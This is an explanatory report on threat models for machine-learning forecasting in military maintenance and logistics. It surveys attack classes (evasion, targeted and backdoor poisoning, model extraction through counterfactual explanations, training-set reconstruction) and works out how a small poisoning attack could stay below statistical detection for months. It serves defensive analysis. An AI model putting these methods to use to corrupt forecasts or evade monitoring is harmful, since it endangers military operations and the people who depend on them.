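# Threat models for machine learning in military readiness and logistics

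## Which military decisions do these models inform?

Armed forces use machine learning to predict which equipment will fail and what supplies units will need, and to plan how to move those supplies. This software finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. An adversary has reasons to watch such models, deceive them or corrupt them. Nobody appears to have publicly documented an attack on a fielded military logistics model, so judgements about the danger rest on experiments with public data, older incidents involving logistics networks and sensors, official documents and military writing. The size of the danger also depends on what people in uniform do with the predictions.

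### Readiness, logistics and the models

Readiness is the extent to which a force has the people, working equipment, supplies and training to do its assigned tasks. Logistics is the supplying, moving and repairing that keeps a force ready, and American officers often call much of this work "sustainment". This work is expensive and often falls short. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, put the Defense Department's spending on weapon maintenance at nearly $90 billion a year. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2026), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, described two decades of declining US readiness. The head of Marine Corps aviation, Lt. Gen. William Swan, said that on average around 62 to 64% of the Corps's aircraft were "mission capable", according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps prototyping AI tools for aviation supply,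 predictive maintenance* (2026).

Crews can maintain equipment in three broad ways, which GAO illustrates with a tyre. In reactive maintenance, they replace the tyre after it fails, which may happen at speed or far from a spare. In preventive maintenance, they replace it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. In predictive maintenance, they use sensor readings and records of earlier failures to replace it shortly before it is likely to fail, so that they avoid a burst without wasting a usable tyre. Crews may use all three methods on different parts of the same vehicle. Predictive maintenance does not always need machine learning, but the larger American programmes now use machine learning for it.

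A machine-learning model is first trained and then put into live use. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit past examples, such as sensor traces from many engines and the date each engine failed. In live use, the trained model receives new readings and returns an output. For a machine part, that output is often its remaining useful life, an estimate of how long the part will work before it fails, usually measured in flights or cycles. The model is later retrained on newer data because engines age and crews change how they fly. False data introduced during training or retraining is a different security problem from false data in live use, because it can corrupt outputs for months until someone finds it, rather than affecting only the outputs computed from it directly.

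Military models also have to work in a contested information environment, where an adversary tries to observe, jam, falsify or delay the data a force relies on. *Data-Driven Sustainment*, an Army article on the Pentagon's media service DVIDS, predicts that an enemy in a large war will attack sustainment directly. Security specialists sort the possible harms by three aims: confidentiality (keeping information from people who should not have it), integrity (keeping it correct) and availability (keeping it within reach of those who need it). Suppose a model forecasts the spare parts a ship will need. A rival who reads the forecast breaches confidentiality, one who alters it breaches integrity, and one who uses jamming to keep it from reaching the ship breaches availability.

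A threat model is a structured description of what a defender wants to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers know and can do, and what they would gain. For a readiness system, the defender might want to protect the failure forecasts for a fleet of tanker aircraft. The attacker might be a foreign intelligence service or a bribed contractor, who would gain by keeping tankers grounded in a week when they are needed. The threat model helps the defender decide where to spend effort and what to leave alone. To work out what an attacker would gain, the defender has to know which decisions the forecasts change.

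### One prediction, from sensor to decision

The US Air Force's main tool of this kind is PANDA, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant. It is the service's system of record, or single official tool, for predictive maintenance and for condition-based maintenance plus (CBM+), the service's term for maintenance done when evidence shows a need. The Air Force's Rapid Sustainment Office developed PANDA with the software company C3.ai. Hardin reports in *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit*, an Air Force news release, that PANDA has reached the maintainers of 16 aircraft platforms across all nine of the service's major commands.

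Predictions depend on data from the aircraft, which maintainers have not always had. The C-130J transport carries sensors and computers that record the behaviour of its engines, avionics, hydraulic actuators and other systems. Roza (2026) reports in *How airmen working on C-130s are leading a ‘revolution’ in aircraft maintenance* that the Air Force did not buy access to the detailed data when it first bought the aircraft, because it believed the C-130J could more or less diagnose itself. Maintainers got the equivalent of a check-engine light, so they resorted to "swaptronics", replacing the part most likely to be at fault, then the next most likely, with each replacement costing tens of thousands of dollars.

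Where data do reach PANDA, the system takes in large, sensitive volumes every day, according to C3.ai's chief executive in a post by AWS, the Amazon cloud business that hosts it. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA* page describes the two methods the system then applies.

Enhanced reliability-centered maintenance analyses the history of component failures to identify parts to consider removing. As a hypothetical example, if a certain valve on a tanker has mostly failed between 900 and 1,100 flight hours, a valve with 880 hours becomes a candidate for removal even though nothing about it looks wrong.

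The other method, the sensor-based algorithm, looks for a component that is degrading or about to fail. The office describes each such algorithm as a series of models that represent one system on the aircraft and simulate its health. In the same invented example, the valve might have only 300 hours of use, but its temperature has drifted from what the models predict for a healthy valve, which triggers an alert. The failure-history method depends on years of maintenance records, many of them entered by hand, while the sensor-based method depends on readings from the past few flights. Someone who wanted to mislead PANDA would therefore have to tamper with different data in each case.

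The alert then goes to a person, and the program office lists several decisions the alert can support. A maintainer can remove the valve before it fails, which avoids an aborted flight and hours of troubleshooting. Supply staff can send a replacement in advance to the base that will need it. Mission planners can compare the predicted health of the aircraft and "select/deploy the most reliable force package", meaning the group of aircraft least likely to fail.

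The stakes are much higher for the later items on that list. Removing a valve too early wastes a valve and some labour, but a wrong prediction of which tankers will last through a month of flying could shape a commander's whole plan, and nobody would discover the error until aircraft began to break. However, the list is the office's own account of what its product offers, and is not evidence that planners already choose aircraft this way.

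### From single parts to whole theatres

Stocking decisions commit a force for longer than a single repair does. The Air Force sends flying units out with readiness spares packages, which should hold enough parts to keep a unit self-sufficient for 30 days. Filling these packages requires predicting which parts will fail. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024) notes that overstocking can be expensive and understocking can threaten the mission. A unit that packed on a bad forecast cannot correct the mistake until resupply arrives. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes supplies for the services, is also building models of demand and has set a target of 85% accuracy in its planned support by September 2026.

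The Marine Corps has begun testing software that proposes whole plans. Defense One's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reports that planners can take days to learn whether a deployed unit has what it needs, because they have to query several databases, check supply levels against maintenance records and build a spreadsheet. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is testing whether Manifest, a platform from the company Tagup, can do this work in hours or less.

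Manifest, which Tagup calls a "logistics decision engine", draws on two bodies of data. On the supply side Tagup has loaded more than 4 million vendors and 16 million parts, and the analysis takes in lead times and locations. On the demand side are the records that headquarters planning has generally left unused, down to every maintenance action on every ground vehicle. From these the command wants comparative courses of action, with figures for the effect of each on readiness, cost and operational risk. (Users can also put questions to it in plain language through a chat interface.)

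A few Marine units already use the platform at lower levels. Tagup credits it with a 25% cut in purchasing costs and a 30% cut in materiel handled in Marine medical logistics, "with no compromise to readiness". Those are the vendor's numbers, and medical supply is a narrower problem than sustaining a dispersed force across the Pacific. Although the $2.1 million contract is small by Pentagon standards, the test moves a model's influence from one part on one aircraft to what a theatre command sends where. It also weakens an informal check, because a planner who receives three finished options is less likely to notice an odd figure than one who assembles the spreadsheet by hand.

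The Maven Smart System operates on another scale altogether. It is a command-and-control platform from the company Palantir, with roots in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI initiative that began in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a graphical interface for intelligence and targeting with a growing list of command functions. Logistics has become one of them:

- Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025) reported that the command responsible for moving American forces and cargo around the world had started using it.
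- Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, relays the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Stanley himself, on newer uses in logistics, supply chain, force readiness and budgeting.
- Since 1 October 2026 authorised Marines at any echelon of the commands that the order covers can get accounts, as Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports. Supply-chain status is among the data they will find there.
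- The Coast Guard is pursuing the system too, according to Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's statement at a conference that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. This growth is weak evidence about supply decisions, because the official tied it to the war with Iran, where Maven was celebrated for speeding up strikes on targets. At the same conference, Stanley conceded that the department is "not good at" understanding its whole data architecture or integrating its supply-chain workflows and logistics back to procurement. The Pentagon has asked for more than $1.5 billion to widen access in fiscal 2027, but anonymous sources cautioned in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven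 Smart System program director* (2026) that it has disclosed little about progress beyond fragmented deployments. For now, commanders seem to use Maven more to view logistics data than to get supply forecasts that they follow.

Models that direct the movement of supplies are even further from use. The U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* argues that the Army should build tools that monitor ports in the Indo-Pacific, predict when they will degrade, and reroute shipments, but this proposal is not based on a fielded system.

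### How far people act on the forecasts

The Defense Department issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. Twenty years later, GAO found that the services had pilot programmes but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. The department's Inspector General also audited predictive maintenance in 2022 and found that the services did replace parts "periodically" based on forecasts but had not fully implemented it on any weapon system, as FedScoop's *Watchdog* reported.

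The Army had fitted predictive technology to all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters, but some of its officials still considered the practice somewhat experimental. The Navy had tested how a crew responds to predictive prompts on only one ship, the destroyer USS Mason. The Air Force had started with a limited number of components on the KC-135 tanker in 2019 and expanded the effort two years later. Officials cited accidents on the Apache and the F/A-18 fighter that predictions may have prevented, but they acknowledged that these examples came from limited experience.

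Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022) highlighted one cause from GAO's report, the lack of buy-in among rank-and-file maintainers. All four services similarly told the Inspector General that overburdened crews hesitate to work on something that has not broken yet, or to change a maintenance schedule without understanding why, according to a passage quoted in a Cipher Brief column. Their hesitation is understandable, because acting on a forecast means doing work now to prevent a failure that may never happen. Swan told DefenseScoop that maintainers traditionally remove a part when it breaks, and the repair shop then confirms the fault on a test bench. He would accept a forecast instead at a probability of "90% or so". The Marine Corps planned to give its own predictive tool to a unit in Yuma, Arizona, in the summer of 2026.

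Crews benefit more from software that helps them diagnose a fault that has already occurred. Airmen built such a system for the C-130, the Advanced Maintenance Analytics and Troubleshooting System, which traces a fault to its root cause and then forecasts when it may recur. Roza reports that it has already saved $180 million. Maintainers will probably trust tools that reduce their immediate workload sooner than tools that add to it, so a defender might expect them to start relying on the work-saving tools first.

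GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) made 16 recommendations. GAO's tracking page, with updates up to January 2026, lists nine as implemented and seven as open. Every service now has an office in charge of predictive maintenance, and all but the Marine Corps have an implementation plan that satisfied GAO. Six of the seven open recommendations concern measurement. The Army, the Marine Corps and the Air Force had not yet shown GAO quantifiable metrics for judging predictive maintenance or procedures for monitoring its results. The Navy had done both, with measures such as maintenance hours per flight hour and the mean time between failures. The Army does not expect its first formal predictive-maintenance programmes until fiscal 2027.

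Auditors treat the failure to track forecast accuracy as a management problem, but it is also a security problem. A unit that does not track how often its forecasts come true does not know its model's normal error rate, so it could not spot a corrupted model by a rise in errors. Without this tracking, it is also unclear how much units now rely on the forecasts. By Hardin's account, PANDA routinely generates over 30,000 recommendations and alerts, but that figure does not show how many parts were removed because of them. GAO's finding is four years old, and the newer tools suggest that use has grown since then, though by how much is unknown.

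### What the decisions are worth to an adversary

Subverting a model helps an adversary only to the extent that its false outputs lead people to act or hold back. In a hypothetical case where an adversary plants 100 false alerts, maintainers who follow one alert in twenty would make about five needless removals, while those who follow nine in ten would make about 90. The effect also depends on the threshold for action. Under Swan's rule of thumb, raising a forecast from 60% to 85% doesn't change the decision, but lowering one from 92% to 85% cancels a replacement.

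False reassurance is the more worrying case, though slow adoption has inadvertently limited the risk. GAO's audit noted that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps did not regularly use predictions to postpone preventive maintenance on any aircraft. If a model wrongly predicted that a part was healthy, the crew was in roughly the same position as with no model, because the usual inspections still took place. Once a unit starts to lengthen its inspection intervals based on these predictions, the same error removes the inspection that would have caught the fault. Cutting unneeded scheduled work is one of the main benefits officials hope for, so this risk should grow as the programmes succeed.

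Something similar is true of availability. Losing a forecasting tool for a week is a nuisance to a unit that still has its old methods, but much worse for one that has given them up. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. This consolidation is sensible, but it leaves fewer alternatives during an outage.

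Unlike the other threats, a breach of confidentiality can do harm even if every maintainer ignores the forecast, because an enemy who reads it can still learn about the condition of the fleet.

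## How does threat modelling for machine learning differ from ordinary cybersecurity practice?

Most cybersecurity methods apply unchanged to a machine learning system that forecasts readiness. An enemy who reads a fleet's failure forecasts, for example, has committed an ordinary breach, and security teams were planning against breaches long before such models existed. These methods have trouble with attacks that make the forecast wrong even though nobody breaks in or alters a file without permission.

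### Diagrams, boundaries and STRIDE

To start an ordinary threat model, the security team decides what it wants to protect and then draws a data-flow diagram with four kinds of element: processes (running software that works on data), data stores (databases and archives), external entities (people or outside services) and data flows (the traffic between the others). In a hypothetical system that forecasts demand for tanker parts, the mechanic would be an external entity, the program that cleans maintenance records a process, the archive of those records a data store, and the nightly upload from base to archive a data flow.

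The team then marks trust boundaries, the lines where data pass from one party's control to another's. An upload from a contractor's repair shop to the Air Force archive would cross one. The team examines whatever crosses a boundary and assumes that any element that interacts only with elements on its own side is safe.

For the examination many teams use STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose name spells out six kinds of threat. In the invented tanker system they might look like this:

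- Spoofing: an intruder logs in as a mechanic.
- Tampering: someone changes engine readings during the upload.
- Repudiation: a clerk deletes a record and can deny it later, because no log ties the deletion to a name.
- Information disclosure: an outsider reads the forecasts.
- Denial of service: a flood of traffic keeps planners from getting any forecasts.
- Elevation of privilege: a user with permission to view records gains the power to change them.

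Each threat category applies only to some elements of the diagram. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) follows the standard mapping. A process is open to all six threats. A data flow is open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and a data store is open to those three plus repudiation. An external entity is open only to spoofing and repudiation. The team goes through the diagram element by element and writes down every threat that applies. In a large system, it checks only the flows that cross a boundary. It then ranks the threats and chooses defences.

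STRIDE helps a team work out what could go wrong, and ATT&CK shows defenders how real intruders behave. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATT&CK and describes it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as getting a first foothold, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as a phishing email. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026), the part that covers office and cloud networks has held 15 tactics and 227 techniques since the release of 13 October 2026. Separate parts cover mobile phones and industrial control systems. A readiness system needs this kind of protection as much as a payroll system does, so a defender of the invented tanker system could use ATT&CK to trace a plausible path from a phishing email to a stolen password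 to the archive server, and check at each step whether anyone would notice.

### The attacker's goal, capability and knowledge

The standard account of what machine learning adds is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. It classifies attacks on predictive models, the kind that produces failure forecasts, separately from attacks on generative models. It describes each attack by the stage at which it happens (training or live use) and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

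Those last three are best considered separately because they vary independently. In a hypothetical case, an engineer at the company that built a model may know it completely but be unable to alter any readings, while a mechanic who has never heard of the model adds to its training data every day.

The goals are still availability, integrity and confidentiality, as in ordinary cybersecurity. Vassilev and colleagues follow the field's usual practice of calling confidentiality "privacy", and they apply it to the model as well as its training data. They list six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control training data, the model's internal numbers, the inputs in live use, or the source code of the learning algorithm, or may have query access, which means submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can change training examples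 but not the answers attached to them. For a maintenance model, that would describe someone who can alter old sensor traces but not each part's recorded failure date.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to send queries. Grey-box attackers fall in between. For example, they may know the design but not the learned parameters. White-box attacks rest on strong assumptions, and Vassilev and colleagues justify studying them mainly as a way to test systems against the worst case. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical because they use the system's normal interfaces.

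The main attack classes combine these variables in different ways. The examples in the last column are all invented.

| Attack class | Goal | What the attacker must have | Example in a tanker-parts forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity | Control of live inputs, or query access | Small changes to temperature readings make a worn valve look healthy |
| Targeted poisoning | Integrity | Control of some training data | False repair records make the model wrong about one type of valve |
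| Backdoor poisoning | Integrity | Control of training data and live inputs | The model works normally until a chosen pattern appears in the readings |
| Availability poisoning | Availability | Control of some training data | Bad records make the forecasts useless for every aircraft |
| Model poisoning | Integrity or availability | Control of the model's internal numbers | A supplier delivers an altered model |
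| Energy-latency attack | Availability | Query access | Queries that are slow to process tie up the server |
| Model extraction | Confidentiality | Query access | A user builds a copy of the model from its inputs and outputs |
| Membership inference and reconstruction | Confidentiality | Query access | Repeated queries reveal facts about the repair records used in training |

Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks, including those on the platform that hosts a model, to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies. A defender who used only this table would therefore overlook the theft of a model file from a server.

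MITRE keeps a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ordinary threat models "remain essential" but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. The catalogue is growing fast. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* reports about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques, under 16 tactics. EC-Council, a body that trains security staff, now counts 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so these numbers go out of date quickly.

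According to CyberDefenders, two of the 16 tactics have no counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers the access an attacker can have, from querying a public interface to possessing the model's parameters. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a stand-in model offline and practising on it. A military defender may get more use from a field that MITRE added in September 2025, which grades each technique by the evidence behind it. The grade "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. There is no public case of an attack on a military logistics model, so a defender has good reason to check the grade before spending money on countering a technique.

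### A hospital system, worked through

Jaal and Bahsi examined how much of this an ordinary threat model could cover. In their case study, sensors measure a patient's blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen, and a phone app sends the readings to a medical institution, where a machine-learning model makes predictions that help staff choose a treatment. Predictive maintenance works in much the same way, with an aircraft in place of the patient and maintainers in place of the medical staff. Jaal and Bahsi assumed that the institution builds and runs its own model, so they could include the model's whole life cycle in their diagram.

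Their diagram has two external entities (patients and doctors), ten processes, two data stores and 25 data flows. Four of the processes, one store and nine flows belong to the machine-learning part. The central healthcare system sends raw data to a data-engineering process, which cleans and labels them. The labelled data go to a training process, the trained model goes to a tuning process, and the finished model goes into a registry, which the central system queries for predictions. A monitoring process regularly tests the model against labelled data, because accuracy can fall when the incoming data change or a software update introduces an error.

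The symbol chosen for the model affects which threats a team considers. Some earlier researchers drew the model as an external entity, as if it were a user. STRIDE's mapping assigns only spoofing and repudiation to external entities, so a team that followed it would never consider whether someone could alter or steal the model. Jaal and Bahsi drew the registry as a data store, so the mapping includes both threats.

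They marked six trust boundaries, three of them around the learned components, one each for data engineering, model development and model operation. They closely examined the flow of labelled data across the boundary from data engineering into model development, because different teams may handle its two ends and because it would interest anyone who wanted to poison the model. They left out the flow of the trained model to tuning, which stays inside one boundary, because they assumed that the organisation's procedures protect it.

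The exercise produced 18 threats to the learned components, ten conventional and eight adversarial (their word for attacks aimed at the model, its algorithm or its data). Both kinds often affect the same data flow. For example, tampering with the query that carries a patient's data to the model gives an evasion attack. Disclosure of the query through eavesdropping is an ordinary crime, but an attacker who collects enough queries and answers can also train a shadow model and practise evasion attacks on it. Denial of service means swamping the registry with needless queries. Elsewhere in the diagram, an attacker who poses as the data-engineering process can feed false labelled data into training, and one who gets past the registry's access checks can replace the whole model.

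Jaal and Bahsi did not test any attacks, and their results were only lightly checked. Four experts from their own professional networks reviewed the threats and agreed that all were relevant, but said the list omitted rogue employees and other insiders, human error, physical attacks, privilege escalation and backdoors. Jaal and Bahsi replied that these are not specific to machine learning, but accepted that insiders and privilege escalation should be reconsidered and that backdoors could be introduced while a model is being developed. Insiders were omitted because the method relies on trust boundaries, which separate the people a team trusts from those it does not, and an insider is already on the trusted side.

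An analyst using only STRIDE would have missed more than the experts listed. The word "tampering" does not suggest a change too small for a person to notice, or a false record that does its damage months later. Jaal and Bahsi took such attacks from published lists, including an earlier edition of NIST's, and sorted them into STRIDE's six categories. STRIDE also has no natural category for an authorized user who logs in correctly and enters false information, which is a serious gap for an archive that mechanics fill partly by hand. Tampering comes closest, but it usually means a change made without permission. Spoofing doesn't fit because the user is who they claim to be, and repudiation doesn't fit because the log holds their name.

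### Where the ordinary method runs short

Ordinary security relies heavily on distinguishing people who may use a system from people who may not, but an attack on a model does not always require unauthorized access. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that many provisions of the main American anti-hacking law depend on "unauthorized access", which many attacks on models may not require. Spammers, for example, have for decades written messages that filters let through, without tampering with the filters.

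How far this holds for a military forecast depends on whether the attacker queries the model or tampers with the data fed into it. To query a tool like PANDA, someone needs an account on a military network, so an outsider would have to break in or recruit a user. Ordinary access control is therefore the main defence against attacks through queries. The hospital study supports this, since copying a model through repeated queries may first require an attacker to get round conventional query limits. Input data is harder to protect because sensor readings come from machines in the field and some maintenance records may come from contractors, who could misreport a repair without hacking anything.

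Flaws in machine learning models are also harder to repair. When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, the vendor can usually rewrite the faulty code and send out a patch, but a flaw that a model has learned from its data isn't in any particular line of code. Musser and colleagues point out that removing it may mean retraining the model, which may be expensive, that the retrained model may do worse on legitimate inputs, and that in some cases no fix is feasible. Defenders also have little theory to guide them. Cryptographers can prove some methods secure under stated conditions, whereas Vassilev and colleagues report no comparable proofs for the widely used learning algorithms, so defenders mostly adopt measures because they appear to work. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to AI, and presented it as support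 for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

This difference is probably smaller for maintenance models than for the large models that dominate the research. Owners of maintenance models retrain them regularly anyway, and a model that reads a few dozen sensor channels should take little compute to train. But retraining on a corrupted archive reproduces the flaw, so the owners must first find the bad records, which takes more work than the retraining. Some conventional machines, such as old industrial controllers, are also hard to patch, and their owners generally leave the weakness in place and build other protections around it. Musser and colleagues expect the owners of AI systems to do the same.

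Detection may be the hardest problem. An altered file no longer matches its checksum (a short code computed from its contents), but a wrong forecast triggers no such alert, because sound models are also sometimes wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 parts fail across a fleet each month and that a sound model misses 8% of them, or 16. If the misses are independent, the standard deviation is about four (√(200 × 0.08 × 0.92), or 3.8). An attacker who hides four more failures a month raises the expected count to 20, but a sound model would miss 20 or more in about one month out of six, so nobody would investigate. Over a year, the same attack adds 48 misses to an expected 192. The standard deviation for the year is only about 13, so anyone keeping count would notice the increase.

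So the record-keeping that auditors had yet to see from most of the services would expose a slow, widespread attack but do little against one timed for a single week. It also works better for missed failures than for false alarms, because once a crew removes a part early, the part can no longer fail in service, and only a test in the repair shop will show whether the alarm was right. Even a clear drop in accuracy can have an innocent cause, such as a fleet's move from a mild climate to a desert. Musser and colleagues add that spotting an attack may take data-science skills that many security teams lack.

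Access control can establish that a particular mechanic entered a record and that nobody has changed it since, but it cannot establish that the record is true, for example that a valve really failed at 940 hours. Provenance, a record of where data came from and who changed them, has the same limit, though it helps investigators find everything else that came from a suspect source. Auditors and accountants have long known this about ledgers, but machine learning can spread the damage further. A false entry in a training set can shift the forecasts for aircraft that the entry does not describe, whereas one in an ordinary database misleads the people who look it up.

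### The case for keeping one process

Many specialists have examined these differences and concluded that existing security practice can handle them. The best-documented version of this view comes from a July 2022 workshop of people from industry, academia, law and government, convened by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a technology-policy programme at Stanford. In their report, published in April 2023, Musser and colleagues acknowledge all the problems with patching and detection, but the participants did not think the differences were great enough to justify a separate set of processes for AI.

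The participants judged three existing cybersecurity processes broad enough for many kinds of AI flaw: the numbering system for known flaws (CVE), the scoring system for their severity (CVSS) and the routine by which researchers warn vendors before going public. They also advised against new anti-hacking laws aimed at attacks on AI, since malicious attacks of this sort are probably illegal already. The report notes that individual authors do not necessarily endorse every recommendation. It also warns organisations not to hand AI security to their existing teams without extra training and resources.

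Later evidence gives this view some support. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, examined 854 software repositories used in machine learning. The most frequent weaknesses were familiar from ordinary security work: denial of service, poor checking of inputs and buffer overflows (programs writing past the end of their allotted memory). More than half of Jaal and Bahsi's threats were also conventional. Foundjem and colleagues nonetheless conclude that traditional frameworks offer only partial protection. They collected 93 distinct threats to machine-learning systems, of which 55 came from academic literature, 26 from ATLAS and 12 from a public database of AI incidents. Given those sources, the collection is decent evidence that attacks specific to machine learning are possible, but much weaker evidence that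 they are common.

The workshop's participants complained that organisations had no trusted place to share knowledge of attacks, and that most knowledge of AI flaws came from research or from companies testing their own systems. The situation has partly improved. Sixteen organisations, including Microsoft, Siemens and JPMorganChase, contributed to the latest phase of work on ATLAS, and MITRE now has a faster procedure for analysing new incidents. MITRE has also begun to write scripts that let defenders rehearse an attack on their own systems. But ATLAS is a public catalogue, so it does not provide the protected channel that the participants wanted, and it is unlikely to hold much about military systems.

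The two catalogues have started to overlap, which is roughly what the workshop's participants would have wanted. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese security news report, describes the October 2026 additions to ATT&CK, which include prompt injection, where a language model follows text it reads as a command, and the theft of data through AI agents. The same ATT&CK release covers an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The attackers in that case used AI as a tool rather than attacking somebody else's model, and a threat model should list the two separately.

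NIST has kept its separate taxonomy. In November 2026 it released a draft of the next edition, open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft still classifies attackers by goals, capabilities and knowledge, but it concentrates on agents, which are AI systems that act by themselves. (The bulletin uses the term "SI" systems, for super intelligence.) ATLAS has also been expanding its coverage of agents. Someone defending a model that reads engine temperatures will find less relevant material in the new draft than in the 2025 edition's classes for predictive models, and will still need help from someone who knows how a healthy engine behaves.

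## What can an adversary gain from a model's outputs?

An adversary can use a readiness model's outputs to learn its forecasts, build a working copy of the model, or recover facts about its training records. An adversary with no access to the network can still watch the flights and convoys that follow from the forecasts, and may learn enough to plan an ambush.

### Reading the forecasts

An enemy who sees a forecast that a squadron will run out of fuel pumps in March learns when that squadron will be weakest, and one who sees a delivery plan learns where to intercept the trucks. Spies already steal similar information from ordinary logistics networks. In May 2025 IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, published a joint advisory on Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The unit had targeted companies delivering aid to Ukraine and internet-connected cameras at Ukrainian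 border crossings. SecurityWeek reports that one priority was shipping manifests with train, plane and container numbers, which show what is heading to Ukraine and when.

A forecast may give an enemy weeks of warning, whereas a manifest covers a shipment that someone has already arranged. But a forecast is only a probability, and it is out of date once the part arrives. An enemy learns almost nothing from one prediction about one valve, but predictions for every valve on every tanker amount to a readiness report on the fleet. A defender should therefore worry most about accounts that can view or export the whole fleet's forecasts.

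### Copying the model

In model extraction, the attacker submits many inputs, records the answers, and trains a second model to reproduce them. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes attackers who know the training data or have a similar dataset from those with neither, who must invent inputs and refine them using the model's answers.

Copies of a model can be very accurate when its outputs include explanations. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack on decision trees, which predict by comparing inputs with a series of thresholds (such as whether the temperature is above 80 degrees), and random forests, which combine many trees. The attack uses counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would have changed the output. Suppose a system recommends replacing a valve running at 90 degrees and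 adds that it would have recommended keeping it if it had been running at 84. This reveals one of the model's thresholds. The attacker divides the possible inputs at 84 degrees, queries the middle of each part, and continues until no part contains another threshold.

Khouna and colleagues tested this on public datasets on income, credit, reoffending and similar topics. Their copies gave the same answer as the original for every possible input, and needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier method for copying single trees exactly. In the worst case, the number of queries grows as (n/p)^p for n thresholds spread over p measurements, which is about 100 for 20 thresholds on two measurements but ten billion for 100 thresholds on ten. The forests in the experiments needed far fewer queries than that, and the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest.

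The 2025 NIST taxonomy rates the attacker's chances lower, reporting that nobody can recover a model exactly through queries and that even building a functional equivalent is computationally prohibitive. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because extraction can be intractable in general and still be easy for one family of models whose outputs are unusually informative.

Military maintainers are reluctant to change a schedule without understanding why, but the explanations of a model's forecasts that would persuade them would also help a spy. A reasonable compromise would be to explain forecasts for real aircraft but not let users enter invented readings, since an attacker who cannot choose the inputs learns about the model much more slowly.

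A copied maintenance model is also of limited use on its own, because forecasting the condition of someone else's fleet requires that fleet's current sensor readings. Without them, the thief mostly learns which measurements trigger an alert and at what level. The copy may be more useful for practising other attacks, as in the hospital study.

### Recovering the training data

Model inversion recovers facts about the data a model learned from. In the classic version, the attacker starts with an arbitrary input and adjusts it until the model assigns it to one class with high confidence. The result resembles a typical member of that class, but NIST points out that it is not an actual training record. An attacker might get the typical sensor trace of a failing engine from a maintenance model. An enemy would probably be more interested in property inference, a related attack that estimates facts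 about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of engines that failed before 500 hours.

Some models can reveal individual training records. Each end point of a decision tree may store a count of the training records that reached it, so every tree in a forest gives totals that the training data must match, like the row and column sums in a number puzzle. Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues gave such totals to a solver, which searched for the most likely set of records (*Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, 2025).

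The forests in this experiment used differential privacy, a defence that adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. The parameter ε sets the strength of the defence. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is 2.7 when ε is 1 and 148 when ε is 5, so smaller values protect better. With ten trees of medium depth and data on criminal offenders, random guessing got 21% of the attributes wrong. The attack got 7% wrong at ε = 5, 16% at ε = 1 and 29% at ε = 0.1, so only the strongest setting made it less accurate than guessing. At that setting, the forests often predicted no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer. A few very small or very large forests balanced privacy and accuracy better.

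These results come from conditions that somewhat favor the attacker. Gorgé and colleagues assumed white-box access, and each forest was trained on only 100 records with yes-or-no attributes, whereas a fleet's archive may hold many thousands of records with continuous readings. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) warns that the risk grows when an owner releases several models trained on the same data. Successive versions of a regularly retrained maintenance model share most of their data, so an adversary who collected several versions might learn more than from any single one.

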